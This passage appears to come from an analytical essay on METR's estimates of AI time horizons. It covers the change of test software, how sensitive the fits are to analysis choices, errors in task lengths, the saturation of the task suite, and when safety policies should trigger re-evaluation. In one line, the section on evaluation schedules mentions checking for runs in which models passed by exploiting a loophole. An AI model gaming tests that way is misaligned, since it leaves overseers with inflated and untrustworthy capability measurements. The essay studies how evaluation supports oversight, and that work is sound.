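METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the first version. It left out the others because some were no longer publicly available, some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been far behind the frontier when they came out. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models.

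### New tasks or new software

METR changed its test software at the same time, from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. For three models it published horizons for every combination of suite and software, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
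| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for o3. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect, while the software change lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. But for GPT-4o, the software change alone cut the horizon by about a third on the old tasks, as much as the new tasks did with Vivaria.

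Some of this is noise between runs. METR compared five models task by task on the old suite, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that its old scaffold, including the prompts, elicited slightly better performance from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, a larger change than o3's, but the difference in its scores wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5 wasn't in either comparison, so it isn't known how much of its 55% rise came from the tasks.

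Elicitation also differs between models by design. Before each evaluation, METR tries the new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold (such as a plain ReAct loop or a developer's own product, like Claude Code or Codex), and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from choosing a scaffold because it happened to score well on the test tasks. But the resulting horizon measures the model together with the scaffold METR chose for it.

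### How much a few tasks matter

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how sensitive its horizons are to choices in the analysis. In one test, for every pair of model and task family, METR refitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family and then predicted their results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models had the lowest squared error and log loss of about a dozen kinds of curve. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as the published horizons do, apparently adds enough noise to make the predictions worse.

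This is a good test of whether the curve carries over to new families from the same source, but not of whether it carries over to new models, because each prediction uses the same model's results on other families.

The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on the analysis. The last column below gives the chance of success on a 12-hour task, calculated from each analysis's 50% and 80% horizons.

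| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Chance on a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 h | 0.50 |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | 0.43 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.42 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 0.41 |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 0.34 |

Oddly, in the second row, improving the model's record on very short tasks *lowers* its horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures steepens the curve and brings the 50% point back down. Isotonic regression can't behave like this, because raising some labels never lowers any of its fitted values.

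The private tasks are those whose prompts and solutions METR hasn't published. Leaving out the public ones, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model did extremely well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR suspects that the model is just good at optimisation problems and that a handful of tasks can change a horizon this much. Training on leaked solutions could also explain the high scores, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

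Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, too few to estimate a model's success rate on long tasks precisely from those results alone. Even if the tasks were independent draws from the source of all future long tasks, Hoeffding's inequality, a distribution-free bound, would give their average success rate a margin of ±0.22 at 90% confidence. METR avoids so wide a margin by fitting a curve that uses the short tasks to help predict success on the long ones, so failures on 5-minute tasks can affect a claim about 12-hour ones.

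METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which until March 3, 2026 had included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although no run or label changed.

### Errors in the task lengths

Evaluators know a binned grader score exactly, but they have to estimate task length. METR found that about 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR uses researchers' estimates when it has no successful timed attempt. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite have measured times.

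The probabilities can still be right despite these errors. If METR overestimated every length by half, every horizon would be 50% too long, but a prediction for a new task would be right as long as METR overestimated that task's length by half too. Predictions can be wrong when the lengths of new tasks come from a different method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If researchers' estimates for long tasks were off by that factor compared with timed attempts, then with a slope of 0.81, a task with a predicted chance of success of 0.50 would really have a chance of 0.34 or 0.66.

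In the same reanalysis, the trend was more robust than the horizon estimates themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change this result and can't be tested with the public data.

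### Models beyond the suite

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the benchmark nearly saturated. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval covers task lengths that the suite doesn't contain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

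METR published its next revision on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

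No task in the January suite was as long as a working week, so reweighting the old runs could not have predicted success on tasks of that length. An evaluator could have extended the logistic curve to 40 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line.

The open-ended tasks also change the label. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A curve fitted to automatically checked tasks does not predict performance on either of these, however accurate it is on the tasks it was fitted to.

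### Eleven records in fourteen models

METR's data also allow a simple test of whether successive models are exchangeable.

Call a model a record if its horizon is longer than that of every model before it. If the order of release were random, the second model would be a record with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of records among 14 models is then

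$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{14} \approx 3.3.$$

METR lists 11 of the 14 models in the January revision as state of the art. If the models had been released in random order, the chance of 11 or more setting a record would be about 1 in 900,000.

That probability exaggerates the case, because METR chose which models to re-estimate and left out some that had been far from the frontier, which inflates the count of records. The first version of the programme covered a wider range of models and had 17 records among 33, where a random order would average 4.1, although METR favoured notable releases there too. Selection alone is still a poor explanation, because if METR had picked the record-setters out of a random sequence, that sequence would have needed about 34,000 models to contain 11 records on average.

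So the next frontier model will probably outperform all earlier ones, and its result will probably fall above an interval between the lowest and highest past results. Extrapolating the trend is more sensible, but that replaces exchangeability with an assumption that the trend continues. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to fit the horizons, so the exponential growth is purely an observed pattern.

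### When to evaluate again

METR has no fixed evaluation schedule. It tries to evaluate notable releases and gives priority to evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it warns that it may skip models. In mid-2026, the recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the five models in Starace's scaffold experiment. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including time to check for runs that passed by exploiting a loophole.

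Developers' safety policies can require evaluations on a schedule. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 8, 2026, sets rules for the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 committed Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an external review of a report, according to Anthropic's change log.

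On METR's trend, time horizons double every 131 days, so they grow 2.6-fold in six months. If reports were six months apart and slopes were between 0.6 and 0.8, the newest model just before a report would have a 64% to 68% chance on a task that the best model at the time of the last report solved half the time. If reports were three months apart, the chance would be 57% to 60%. These are averages over a smooth trend, and a single release can exceed them on the day it comes out.

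A policy could instead tie re-evaluation to training compute, to a measured gain in capability or to the arrival of a new elicitation method. Each trigger would catch different changes:

| Change | Elapsed time | More training compute | Measured capability gain | New elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model from a much larger training run | At the next date | Yes | If its results improve | No |
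| New model, same scores, more convincing failures | At the next date | Only if training used more compute | No | No |
| Better scaffold for an existing model | At the next date | No | Only if someone reruns the tests with it | Yes |
| Users bring longer or different tasks | At the next date | No | No | No |
| Experts apply a stricter standard to the same work | At the next date, if they label new runs | No | No | No |

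Elapsed time is the only trigger in the table that eventually catches every kind of change, but it is also the slowest. Training compute is easy to measure, but a trigger based on it would miss a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate, because the scaffold uses no training compute. A trigger based on new elicitation methods would catch that scaffold, but only if someone tracks what users and other developers have built.

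Capability gains seem like the most direct trigger for re-evaluation, but evaluators need a working measurement to detect them. If a policy required a full evaluation whenever a model's time horizon doubled, an evaluator couldn't reliably tell when a model as strong as Opus 4.6 had met that condition, because the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three doublings. The policy can also trigger a false alarm. If an automatic grader passes a larger share of a new model's failures, the model's measured capability rises while its real success rate stays the same. The false alarm would be useful because the old calibration map is wrong in this case, but only if the evaluation that follows includes trusted labels on the new model's runs.

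The same condition applies to a re-evaluation date set in a policy. An evaluator can publish a new report every three months and still convert scores to probabilities with a map fitted to last year's models.
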